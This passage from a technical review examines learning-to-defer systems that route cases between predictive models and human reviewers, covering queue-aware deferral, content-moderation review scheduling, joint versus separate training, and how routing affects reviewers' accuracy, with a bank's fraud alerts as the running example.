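| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 4,655 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 23,600 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 21,835 |

Ignoring the queue was usually the most harmful mistake. The exception was the larger model on school maths, where it was right about 95% of the time and rarely needed an expert.

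Learning the accuracy matters less when the confidence score is good. On two of the maths tests, treating the rate of agreement among answers as the probability of being correct had lower regret than KL-PBD, which used reviews to confirm what the score already showed. On the medical questions, the score was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time.

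The greedy learner's regret depended heavily on luck. With an even smaller model on NuminaMath, it ranged from 11 to 10,658 across the 100 runs. The runs that deferred least had the highest regret, which is consistent with early lucky streaks having stopped them from collecting labels.

The researchers also varied the expert's speed on the medical questions, in runs of 50,000 rounds. When the expert had a 20% chance of completing a review each round, KL-PBD+ had a regret of 36, and the matching method that ignored the queue had a regret of 8,605. When the expert finished every review within the round, both had a regret of 42, so a bank whose analysts keep up with their alerts would gain nothing from the more complicated KL-PBD+.

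### Weighing misclassification against congestion

In Saketos and colleagues' model, a deferred case has no answer until an expert reaches it, and each round of waiting adds the same penalty. Lykouris and Weng study content moderation, where the predictor immediately keeps or removes each post and a reviewer may reverse the decision later. Waiting there does harm only if the first decision was wrong, and a review is worthless once people have stopped looking at the post.

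The predictor is given only a post's type, such as text or video, while a reviewer can see how harmful the particular post is. Suppose half of all text posts do 1 unit of harm per period and the other half do 1 unit of good. Whether the platform keeps or removes them all, it loses an average of 0.5 per post per period. If posts stay in view for 100 periods, it loses an average of 50 on each text post that nobody reviews. If 95% of videos do 1 unit of harm per period and the rest do 1 unit of good, removing them all loses an average of only 0.05 per video per period, or 5 over 100 periods.

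The algorithm, BACID, sends a post of type k to review when

β × r_k × ℓ_k ≥ number of type-k posts already waiting,

where r_k is the average loss per period without review and ℓ_k is the lifetime. The researchers set β to 1/√(K × ℓ_max) for K types with a longest lifetime of ℓ_max. In the example, β is about 0.07. A text post joins the queue if no more than three texts are waiting, and a video joins only if no other video is.

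BACID also chooses what reviewers read next, using the MaxWeight rule from queueing theory. For each type of post, it multiplies the number waiting by the chance that reviewers finish one in a single period, then picks the oldest post of the type with the highest product. If reviewers have a 50% chance of finishing a short post and a 20% chance of finishing a long one, two waiting short posts give a product of 1.0 and four waiting long ones give 0.8, so reviewers read a short post next.

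A larger β sends more posts to review, so fewer errors stand for a post's whole lifetime, but it also allows longer queues. The researchers prove that the loss from errors that are never reviewed exceeds the benchmark by at most w/β per period. The loss from waiting for review is at most K(β × ℓ_max + 1) if the average size of a post's harm or benefit is no more than 1 per period. They choose β to balance the two.

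The benchmark is an ideal system that reviews posts without delay. It can use only the reviewer time available within the same window of at most w periods, so it cannot assign a morning post to an evening reviewer unless the window is long enough to include both.

For example, if all posts are text, one arrives per period, and reviewers can handle half of them, the bounds on regret per period with w = 1 are as follows.

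| Lifetime of a post | Predictor only | Review everything | BACID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 periods | 25 | At least 8.3 | At most 21 |
| 10,000 periods | 2,500 | At least 833 | At most 201 |

Reviewing everything fails because the queue grows by half a post per period until posts expire before anyone reads them. The bounds prove that BACID is better than reviewing everything only when posts have long lifetimes. BACID's regret grows with the square root of the lifetime, while the regret of the two simple policies grows in proportion to it. Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic policy with a fixed rule can beat square-root growth in every setting.

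A fixed threshold on a post's type has the same weakness as the two simple policies. In the worst case, every post falls on the same side of it, so the system reviews everything or nothing.

### Why some reviews should go to learning

BACID requires r_k for each type. When the platform does not know r_k, the usual approach in online learning is optimism, which means using the highest plausible value so that uncertain types get more reviews. Here, optimism about the value of review has the same effect as KL-PBD's pessimism about the predictor.

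Lykouris and Weng show that optimism alone can fail here. In their example, text posts have a lifetime 96 times as long as videos, so leaving a text post unreviewed causes a far larger loss. A queue of text posts builds up first, and the scheduling rule always picks from the longer queue, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video. The platform therefore has no data on videos and keeps them all by default, although 95% are harmful.

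Prioritising texts makes sense for each review taken alone, but the optimistic rule ignores that reviewing one video also improves the automatic decision on every later video. Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem partly because their predictor's answers are fixed. Their system uses labels to learn when to trust an answer, but the labels never change the answer.

The learning version, OLBACID, adds a second queue with room for one post. If it is still quite uncertain whether a type is harmful on average, and this queue is empty, the next post of that type enters it and reviewers take it first. Once the uncertainty is small enough, the type returns to the ordinary rule. The extra regret from learning is at most about K × ℓ_max/√T per period, plus terms that shrink faster, so it falls toward zero as the platform sees more posts.

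Setting aside a fixed group of reviewers to label posts would also produce data. Lykouris and Weng object that this group would keep labelling even when a surge of posts needed attention, and would waste time once the system had little left to learn.

Both algorithms perform poorly with thousands of types, because each type needs its own queue and labels. A third version, COLBACID, puts types with similar review times in one queue. It also estimates harm as a linear function of the post's features, so a review of one type improves the estimates for others. Its regret bound depends on the number of queues and features instead of the number of types.

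### A running price for each agent's time

Some organisations care less about waiting than about how they share out work over the long run. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* covers this situation. Its theorem on several agents gives each one a price λ_a, but in practice nobody knows the right prices in advance. Wu, Kher and Smyth estimate them with a counter for each agent a, called a virtual queue:

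next Q_a = max(0, Q_a + 1 if agent a got this case − α_a),

where α_a is the agent's target share. Each case goes to the agent with the largest μ_a(x) − η × Q_a, so η × Q_a takes the place of the price. No case waits in a virtual queue. The counter only records how far an agent has run ahead of its share.

Suppose the analysts' target is 0.1, the predictor's is 0.9, and η is 0.5, the value in the main experiments. Both counters start at zero, and the first alert goes to an analyst. The analysts' counter rises to 0.9, so the next alert goes to an analyst only if the gain from review is above 0.45. Each alert that the predictor takes lowers this threshold by 0.10, to 0.35, 0.25 and so on. After four such alerts it is 0.05, and after five it is −0.05, so the rule would then send an analyst even an alert that the predictor handles slightly better.

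A smaller η keeps the bar steadier and closer to the true shadow price, but lets the shares drift further from their targets. The researchers prove that regret is at most ηT plus the regret from learning each agent's accuracy. With η at 0.5, this bound allows a loss of half a correct answer per case and is too weak to be useful, so the support for that setting comes from experiments.

In one experiment, a person and a neural network classified noisy photographs from ImageNet16H. In another, two language models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam. They were right 32% and 47% of the time overall, but the weaker model was better at college chemistry. On both datasets, the method made fewer errors than randomly dividing the cases in the same shares. A combined system is not always more accurate than its better member alone, because the shares may require it to use the weaker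 one too often.

The loss in accuracy from learning while routing cases was clearest in a test on medical images, with two classifiers from different hospitals. When the classifiers received equal shares of the cases, the method's error rate was about 23%. A router that had already seen all the test data and had no limits on shares reached 16%.

Greedy learning failed in the tests by Saketos and colleagues, but here it worked about as well as a method that deliberately experiments. Every agent has a guaranteed share of cases, so an agent with bad luck early on still receives some. The system also receives the true answer after every decision, including the predictor's. A bank often has no such feedback on the alerts it closes automatically.

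Wu, Kher and Smyth also assigned cases in batches, using data on whether bank customers would open a deposit account. Assigning 100 cases at a time gave slightly fewer errors than assigning one at a time. Medium-sized batches did best because very small ones met the target shares unevenly and very large ones delayed learning.

### When a referral may not lead to a review

In many services, unlike the settings discussed so far, a deferral may not lead to a review even when there is time for one. A nurse may ignore an alert, or a patient may not book the screening that a letter recommends, while other patients book without a letter. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* shows that the threshold must then also keep capacity filled.

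In its example, a service has 40 places, and each of 100 people asks for one with a probability of 0.6 if the system flags them and 0.1 if not. Their chances of needing the service are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system ranks them perfectly by those chances. Flagging the top 40 produces 30 requests on average, so ten places stay empty and the service reaches about 21 people who need it. Flagging the top 60 fills every place and reaches about 26 people who need it.

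If there are only ten places and staff fill them at random from the requests, flagging too many people lets weaker requests crowd out stronger ones. Flagging about 30 people is then best. It reaches 7.1 people in need, compared with 7.0 for flagging 40, so the exact threshold hardly matters here. Flagging nobody would still produce ten requests, enough to fill the places, but would reach only five people in need.

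The choice of threshold mattered more in the paper's simulation of sepsis alerts, where common ways of setting it lost up to 40% of the benefit of the best threshold.

### Reviewers who are always right

The queue models from Saketos and colleagues and from Lykouris and Weng both assume that a review reveals the truth, and this assumption affects the routing rule. If experts in the last-round example were wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss from deferral with an empty queue would rise from 0.11 to 0.21. A case with a 20% chance of predictor error would then stay with the predictor even when the experts were idle.

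Reviewers' errors also distort what the system learns. Suppose that on one type of alert a predictor is right 95% of the time and analysts are right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. On a yes-or-no question they agree 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time. A system that treated the analysts' answers as the truth would estimate the predictor's accuracy at 86%, however many labels it collected, and would keep sending analysts cases that the predictor handles better.

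*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption for numerical answers. Its system learns to correct each expert, for instance by subtracting 2,000 from the estimates of an analyst who always puts the amount at risk 2,000 too high. Early corrections are poor and can make a useful expert look worthless, so the algorithm allows for this when choosing whom to ask. But experts in this model charge a fee and never have a backlog, and the system sees the true outcome in every round.

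The evidence on queues comes mostly from simulation. In the question-answering tests, the language models' answers were real, but a random draw determined when each review finished. The average review time was the same for easy and hard cases. Saketos and colleagues suggest that future work let review time depend on the case, since cases that confuse the predictor may also take people longer. A fixed penalty per round also fits poorly where there is a deadline, as with Brazil's instant payments, because a review loses all its value once the deadline passes.

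None of these systems trains a predictor to specialise. Saketos and colleagues keep the language model fixed, and Lykouris and Weng predict with an average for each type or a linear formula. Specialisation could work against a rule that depends on the backlog. In the last-round example, the marginal cost with nine cases waiting was 0.29, so the predictor kept the case with a 20% chance of error. If joint training had raised its error on such cases to 40%, the system would have to defer the case and lengthen the queue, or accept twice the risk of error.

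## Whether joint training is worth its cost

Joint training usually needs more human answers than separate training does, and it fits the predictor to one level of staffing. The bank has to weigh these drawbacks against how many errors specialisation prevents relative to an ordinary predictor with an equally good router.

### The largest possible gap

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) proved limits on this benefit for questions with two possible answers. The limits depend on how flexible the predictor and the router are, as measured by their VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way.

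For example, suppose a rule labels an alert as fraud when the amount is above a cut-off. The bank can label any single alert either way by moving the cut-off. But if one alert is for 100 and another is for 500, no cut-off labels the smaller one as fraud and the larger one as legitimate, so the VC dimension is 1. A linear rule with 20 features has a VC dimension of 21.

Let d be the predictor's VC dimension and d_r the router's. In the worst case, the error rate with separate training exceeds the error rate with joint training by an amount between

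1/(d + 1) and d_r/d.

| Predictor's d | Router's d_r | Limits on the worst-case gap | Extra errors in 2,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 4 | 4.5% to 19% | 91 to 381 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% to 1% | 2 to 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Almost 0 to 0.1% | 0 to 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Almost 0 to 100% | 0 to 2,000 |

For every family of rules of the given size, some mix of cases and some reviewer produce a gap at least as large as the lower limit. The upper limit holds only for the best-chosen families, so a particular network could have a larger gap. Both limits assume unlimited data and perfect training. They also describe the worst case, and real applications may be far from it.

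In one worst case, the predictor can only call every alert honest or every alert fraud, so d is 1 and the lower limit is one half. Of the alerts, 51% are honest, and the analysts call everything honest. Separate training chooses "always honest" because it is right more often. The analysts then make the same mistakes as the predictor, so no router can help, and the error rate is 49%. Joint training chooses "always fraud", sends the honest alerts to the analysts and makes no errors.

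This works only if the router can already tell honest alerts from fraud, in which case the bank could use the router as its predictor. That helps explain why the upper limit is small when the router is much simpler than the predictor.

The theorem allows people to review any number of cases. A cap on review also caps the gap. For any fixed split of the cases, compare a specialised predictor with the ordinary one. The ordinary predictor makes the fewest errors on all cases together, so

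errors the specialised predictor saves on kept cases ≤ errors it adds on deferred cases.

The right-hand side can't exceed the number of deferred cases, so joint training lowers the error rate by at most b. In the example above, if analysts can take only 10% of alerts, the gap falls from 49 percentage points to 8.

For the bank, a limit of 200 errors a day is too loose to be useful. But the inequality also implies that a specialised predictor can prevent ten more errors on the 1,800 alerts it keeps only if it would make at least ten more on the 200 it gives up. This holds exactly only for ideal predictors, since limited data and imperfect training can change the result in either direction.

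Charusaie and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test the effect of model size. Their simulated expert was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five. As they enlarged the predictor and kept the router the same size, the accuracy gap between joint and separate training shrank.

### What this means for large models

VC dimension generally grows with the number of parameters, and modern networks have millions or billions of them, so the lower limit is close to zero. Such models may still need people for cases they cannot decide, but they probably gain little from specialising. They can also be too expensive to retrain, which is one reason Soen and colleagues train only the router.

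Published experiments may overstate the benefit because researchers often deliberately choose weak predictors. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) used a small network that classified only 76.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They explain that a larger network would be nearly perfect and leave almost nothing to defer.

A gap could persist where data are scarce or where the predictor has to stay simple, for instance because the bank must explain each decision to customers.

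Joint training may also add little when a large network stays frozen and training adjusts only a small final layer. Montreuil and colleagues trained systems this way with real people's answers from CIFAR-10H. With five of the six joint losses in their main comparison, the predictor alone was right on 88.6% to 89.2% of images, compared with about 89% for an ordinary predictor. There was little sign that the predictor had specialised, although these averages could hide gains on some images and losses on others.

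### What the human answers cost

With separate training, the predictor can also learn from cases that no reviewer has answered. Suppose the bank knows the outcome of 600,000 past alerts but has analysts' decisions on only 6,000. Charusaie and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that comes from limited data. The predictor's part of this bound is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training cases, so training on all 600,000 alerts instead of 6,000 would make it a tenth as large.

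Their proof assumes that the predictor can represent the best possible rule. This favours separate training, because such a predictor has nothing to gain from specialising. But separate training also did better with a small predictor in their CIFAR-10 experiment when fewer than half of the images had an expert's answer. They also tried training on all images first and then jointly on those with expert answers. This did better than plain joint training but worse than separate training when expert answers were few.

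Several methods reduce the number of answers needed. Charusaie and colleagues propose asking the expert only about cases on which plausible models of the expert's errors disagree. The system learns to predict those errors, then uses its predictions in place of the missing answers when it trains the predictor and router together. Halving the target error rate takes roughly four times as many answers when cases are chosen randomly, but only a roughly fixed number of extra answers with their method. This guarantee holds only if a model can predict the expert's errors perfectly and some predictor and router make no errors, which is unlikely with real analysts.

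*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* starts from a fixed predictor and reduces the number of expert answers needed to train the router. For each training case, the algorithm picks one expert at random. It is more likely to request that expert's answer when the routers still under consideration disagree about the expert. It gives more weight to answers it was less likely to request, to keep the average loss unbiased, and drops routers that perform poorly.

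On ten datasets, the method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries. Much of this reduction comes from asking at most one expert per case. That rule alone halves the number of queries when there are two experts and removes at least 96% of them when there are 26. The experts were simulated, and each was perfect on one class and guessed on the rest.

Ramgolam and colleagues needed only about 100 answers from each expert. They trained one model to predict, from a few of an expert's past decisions, whether that expert would be right on a new image. They then used its predictions to fill in the missing answers for joint training. On CIFAR-10, the resulting system was about 89% accurate, close to its accuracy with all the experts' answers. For the bank's ten analysts, 100 answers each would take five working days, compared with 300 if everyone read the same 6,000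 alerts.

*Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) estimates each expert's accuracy on each class from a small separate set of decisions, so it needs no expert answers on the training images. An expert who was right on nine images out of ten in a class gets an estimate of (9 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 83%. The router compares these estimates with the classifier's output, and it can therefore send cases to a new expert without being retrained.

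A real analyst's accuracy may be harder to learn from a few answers than a simulated expert's. Ramgolam and colleagues' simulated experts were always right on some classes and always wrong on the others, and the researchers warn that inconsistent answers can do disproportionate harm when there are few of them. If an analyst is right 90% of the time, 100 answers measure that accuracy to within about 6 percentage points. If those answers are split equally among ten kinds of alert, the margin for each kind is about 19 points, which is too wide to detect the gains of 0.05 or 0.08 that review brings on alerts like C and D.

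### When reviewers are away

Alves and colleagues object to joint training because a specialised predictor is weakest on the cases that come back to it when analysts are away. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same argument and adds that a specialised predictor cannot be used to advise reviewers. Fraud analysts often look at the model's score when they decide, but a specialised model's score is least reliable on the alerts they review.

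The four alerts P, Q, R and S show how much worse a specialised predictor can do when the analyst is absent. When an analyst takes S, specialisation reduces the total loss from 15 to 3. Without the analyst, the specialised predictor has a loss of 1 + 0 + 1 + 64 = 66, while the ordinary one has a loss of 50. Specialising therefore lowers the loss by 12 on a normal day and raises it by 16 on a day without the analyst, so it reduces the average loss if the analyst is absent on fewer than 12/28, or 43%, of days.

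The bank could address this objection by training for a range of staffing levels. In Okati and colleagues' procedure, it could use a different capacity for each batch, so that the predictor sometimes learns from the hardest cases. Alternatively, it could keep an ordinary predictor for cases the analyst is not there to take. The table compares these options when the analyst is absent one day in five.

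| Predictor | Loss with analyst | Loss without analyst | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answers 4 | 15 | 50 | 22.0 |
| Specialised, answers 2 | 3 | 66 | 15.6 |
| Trained for both situations, answers 2.5 | 3.75 | 59 | 14.8 |
| Specialised, with the ordinary one in reserve for S | 3 | 38 | 10.0 |

The reserve does best here, partly because two predictors with a router between them are more flexible than one. A fair test would compare them with a single larger predictor, which might not need to specialise.

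*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to training for a range of staffing levels. Its system learns while it runs, and the set of available experts can change with every case. The scores of absent experts affect neither the choice nor the loss, and the system must classify a case itself if no experts are available. Under some technical assumptions, its average regret per case shrinks towards zero. The method uses only linear rules, and its guarantee does not show how much accuracy a specialised predictor loses when experts leave.

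Reviewers' skills can change as well as their numbers. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, show that when an expert's accuracy changes, the best predictor stays the same and only the routing rule has to adapt. This result assumes that the predictor can represent the best possible prediction rule. A simpler predictor that specialised around last year's reviewers might need retraining for this year's.

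No published study appears to have directly measured the loss from staff absence. A study would need to remove reviewers from both a specialised system and an ordinary one, then compare the two systems' errors on the cases that return to the model. Alves and colleagues argue that the loss would be serious but do not measure it.

The experiment by Cao and colleagues gives some indication, because the extra-class system's error on photographs more than tripled when they limited deferral to 10%. But any system would do worse after losing so much expert help, and poor ranking of the cases may also have raised the error.

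Montreuil and colleagues provide another indirect measure, the accuracy of each jointly trained predictor without any experts. The results below are for CIFAR-10, after training with 32 simulated experts.

| Training loss | Predictor alone | With experts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.8% | No experts |
| Separated loss | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| PiCCE | 88.0% | 85.9% |
| Extra-class | 87.2% | 71.2% |
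| One-versus-all | 84.4% | 88.0% |
| Repaired softmax | 68.0% | 78.3% |

The four systems with weakened predictors were less accurate with experts than the ordinary classifier was alone, so useful specialisation does not fully explain the drop in their predictors' accuracy. Faults in the loss functions used for training probably explain much of it.

In an extreme case, using the human answers from CIFAR-10H, a system trained with the sixth loss was about 95% accurate with people available, but its predictor alone was right on only 6% to 8% of images. This loss rewards the network for the combined share it gives to the true answer and to every expert who was right, so the network can do well by deferring without learning to classify.

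### Head-to-head comparisons

Few recent studies compare joint training directly with separate training. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, for example, compares joint and two-stage methods only with others of the same kind, and it uses only simulated experts. The comparison by Bary and colleagues is inconclusive because the systems deferred very different shares of cases.

Montreuil and colleagues ran the clearest recent test, on Fashion-MNIST. Each of their eight simulated experts was right 90% of the time on a few classes and 10% of the time on the others. They also made teams of 16 and 32 by copying these eight. All systems had nearly the same number of parameters. The table gives the range of differences across the three team sizes. Its last row gives results from Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 study, which used recorded human decisions.

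| Joint method | Separate method | Experts | Joint minus separate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated loss, two networks | Separated loss, two networks | Simulated | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| Separated loss, shared layers | Separated loss, two networks | Simulated | +0.3 to +0.4 |
| Extra-class loss, shared layers | Separated loss, two networks | Simulated | −2.7 to −2.2 |
| Extra-class loss, shared layers | An older two-stage router | Simulated | +1.7 to +3.0 |
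| RealizableSurrogate | Better of two separate methods | People | −0.2 to +0.8 |

The choice of loss affected accuracy far more than the choice between joint and separate training. The joint system trained with the extra-class loss was about two points more accurate than the older two-stage router, but more than two points less accurate than a better two-stage method.

The gain of 0.3 to 0.4 points from shared layers does not come from specialisation either, because the separated loss trains the predictor on every case. The extra-class loss lets experts' answers affect the predictor, but that predictor was slightly worse on its own than the ordinary one, and the system as a whole performed no better.

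These comparisons put no limit on how many cases a system could defer. Montreuil and colleagues also tested experts who charged fees, which is closer to the bank's situation. At one level of fees, the system with the separated loss deferred about 9% of images. Its errors and fees, with each error counted as 1, totaled 7.7 per 100 images, compared with 8.4 for an ordinary predictor with no experts. The other three joint losses did worse than that predictor, with totals of 9.2 for one-versus-all, 9.6 for the repaired softmax and 13.2 for the extra-class loss.

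With real human decisions, the largest advantage for joint training in the table is 0.8 points, on chest X-rays. For the bank, that would be 16 fewer errors a day. This could well make joint training worthwhile if the advantage held when analysts read only a tenth of the alerts, which the study did not test.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

A decisive experiment would use real analysts' decisions on a stream of cases with known outcomes, such as the bank's alerts. Researchers would train an ordinary predictor and a specialised one with the same design, data and kind of router, and send 10% of alerts to people. They would repeat this with small, medium and large predictors, and with analysts' answers on 1%, 10% and all of the training alerts.

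They would then count errors at 200, 100 and zero reviews a day, with and without an ordinary predictor in reserve. To check whether any gain came from specialisation or just from having two models, they would also test a single ordinary predictor as large as the specialised and reserve predictors combined.

The test need not be very large. Suppose only one of the two systems is right on 3% of alerts. Detecting a difference in accuracy of half a percentage point with 80% probability would then take about 9,400 alerts, or five days' supply. Results also vary between training runs, so each predictor would need to be trained several times.

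The bank could use the results to work out how much absence it could tolerate. For example, suppose specialisation saved 8 errors a day with a full team but added 80 on the 200 alerts meant for analysts when the whole team was absent. Without a reserve, it would reduce total errors only if such absences occurred on fewer than one day in ten.

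## Whether reviewers stay accurate when routing changes their work

The threshold rule treats an analyst's chance of error on an alert as fixed. But once the bank installs a router, its analysts review a different mix of alerts, perhaps more of them, and may see the model's prediction beside each one. If any of this affects their accuracy, the gain from reviewing one alert depends on where the router sends the others.

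### People given the cases a model passes on

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 196 people to each sort 20 distorted photographs into 16 classes. Their model followed Raghu and colleagues' approach, passing on an image when a person was predicted to do better. One group received images selected by the model and knew this. A second group also received images selected this way but was not aware of it, and a third received random images.

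| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Images chosen by the model, people told | 84.5% |
| Images chosen by the model, people not told | 83.7% |
| Random images | 67.1% |

The model alone was right on only 60% of the images it passed to people. The model and the people who knew about the delegation together reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. These figures imply that the model passed on about 17% of the images, not far from the bank's 10%.

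The model had picked images that suit people, so the 17-point lead over the third group does not show that delegation made people more accurate on a given image. Only the comparison between the two groups given chosen images tests the effect of knowing about the delegation, and their 0.8-point difference could easily be chance. Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to people's greater confidence in their own ability, but they measured confidence after the task, so people may have felt confident because they had done well.

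The experiment does support routing based on old records, because the model had learned from other people's earlier labels and the new participants were still good at the images it chose. Letting people do the routing may work less well. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, reports experiments in which joint performance improved when the AI delegated work to people but not when people delegated to the AI.

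### Showing or hiding the model's answer

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested what to tell people about a deferred case. Each of 198 participants viewed 80 photographs that a model had deferred, taken by motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, and said whether each showed an animal. They saw no message for 20 images, a message that the model had deferred for 20, the model's prediction for 20, and both for 20. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half.

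People were 58.4% accurate with no message and 61.9% accurate when told only that the model had deferred. Across all conditions, mentioning the deferral raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, while showing the model's prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%.

Showing the prediction alone did harm because it swayed people more when it was wrong. Compared with no message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images the model got wrong. People already tended to agree with the model on the images it got right, so the prediction could change few of their answers. They were close to guessing on the images it got wrong, which made them easier to mislead.

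If those two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only when the model was right on more than 8.7/(5.1 + 8.7) = 63% of deferred cases. A router defers the cases on which the model is weak, so many systems will fall below that level. In this system, the model was right on 57.7% of all deferred images.

The benefit of telling reviewers that the model has deferred is less certain. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder on images they expected to be difficult, but they did not measure how long people took. Their participants saw the message on only half of their images, whereas a bank analyst would see it on every alert and might soon ignore it. Hemmer and colleagues' participants knew that the model had chosen all their images, but knowing this did not improve their performance.

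Experts can also misuse a good prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. They treated the combined opinion of five specialists as the correct answer.

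The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their assessments towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they were about 4% slower. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The average combines cases where the predictions helped, when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, with cases where they did harm, when the AI was uncertain. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved and wrongly treated it as independent of their own. Both opinions came from the same X-ray, so a radiologist who had already noticed a faint shadow counted it again when the AI responded to it too.

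The researchers then calculated that the best division sends most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If missing a condition is serious enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's help. However, this calculation uses accuracy measured on an ordinary mix of patients. Agarwal and colleagues note that radiologists may change their expectations if they know a system sends them only certain kinds of case.

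A second experiment accounts for that change. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether statements were true. The researchers measured V(x), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after learning that it has a probability x of being true. They assume that the AI's message affects accuracy only through this probability.

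V then predicts how accurate people will be under an untested router. Suppose half of all statements are true, and a system automatically rejects those the AI is confident are false. Perhaps 65% of the remaining statements are true. People who know this percentage but do not see the AI's individual predictions will be right with probability V(0.65) instead of V(0.50).

The researchers used V to predict the accuracy of five systems, then tested them. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The best system automated cases where the AI was confident and showed people the AI's prediction on the rest, but hiding the prediction worked about as well. People made less effort when the AI was confident, though this had little effect on accuracy.

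That experiment used GPT-4o. The researchers also estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. The best system would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

People's use of advice also changes with experience, which a single session cannot show. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the AI or stopped checking it as carefully, and we cannot tell which from the rejection rate alone.

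### When positive cases become more or less common

Routing also changes how often analysts see fraud, which matters because people tend to miss a target more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time, and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

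Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar difference among specialists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the cases in that work, including the added ones, had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session.

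| Setting | Share with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms among healthy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session | 50% | 12% | 27% |

The radiologists had missed 15 cancers in normal work. In the laboratory, all six readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The two settings differed in the share of cancers, and the radiologists also knew that the laboratory readings would not affect a patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made them less careful. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

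Suppose the bank's analysts have been reading alerts of which 1% are fraud, and a new router sends them 200 a day, half of which are fraud. If the radiologists' error rates applied to the analysts, the old records would predict 30 missed frauds and 20 false alarms a day, but the analysts would actually miss 12 frauds and raise 27 false alarms. The old records would understate the value of review, especially because a missed fraud costs far more than a false alarm.

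A different router could have the opposite effect. If the predictor blocks every obvious fraud and sends analysts only alerts that are probably false alarms, fraud becomes rarer in their work and they may miss a larger share of it.

Much of the effect seems to come from people changing how much evidence they require before they report a target. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory research in which the share of positive cases did not change how well radiologists ranked cases by suspicion. If that holds for fraud, the bank could ask analysts for a probability and apply its own cut-off. People also tend to end a search earlier when targets are rare, and asking for probabilities would not help with alerts that an analyst stopped examining too soon.

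Other remedies have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts an attempt to reduce the effect in seven ways. Mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they were right was the only one that improved detection, but it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect particularly stubborn.

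The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. A router sends people difficult cases, so this exception may not apply to routed cases.

### Fatigue and time pressure

The number of cases can affect a reviewer's accuracy even when nothing else changes. Suppose an analyst has time to read 30 short alerts. The predictor has a 40% chance of error on 15 of them and a 20% chance on the other 15. The analyst's recorded error rate is 10%, so the gain from review appears to be 0.30 on the first group and 0.10 on the second, and the threshold rule sends all 30 to the analyst.

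Now suppose the 10% rate came from light days, and the analyst gets 25% of alerts wrong after the first 15.

| Alerts the analyst reads | Expected errors with fixed accuracy | Expected errors with fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| The 15 on which the predictor is worst | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All 30 | 3.0 | 5.25 |

The allocation that is best with fixed accuracy is now worse than sending half as many alerts.

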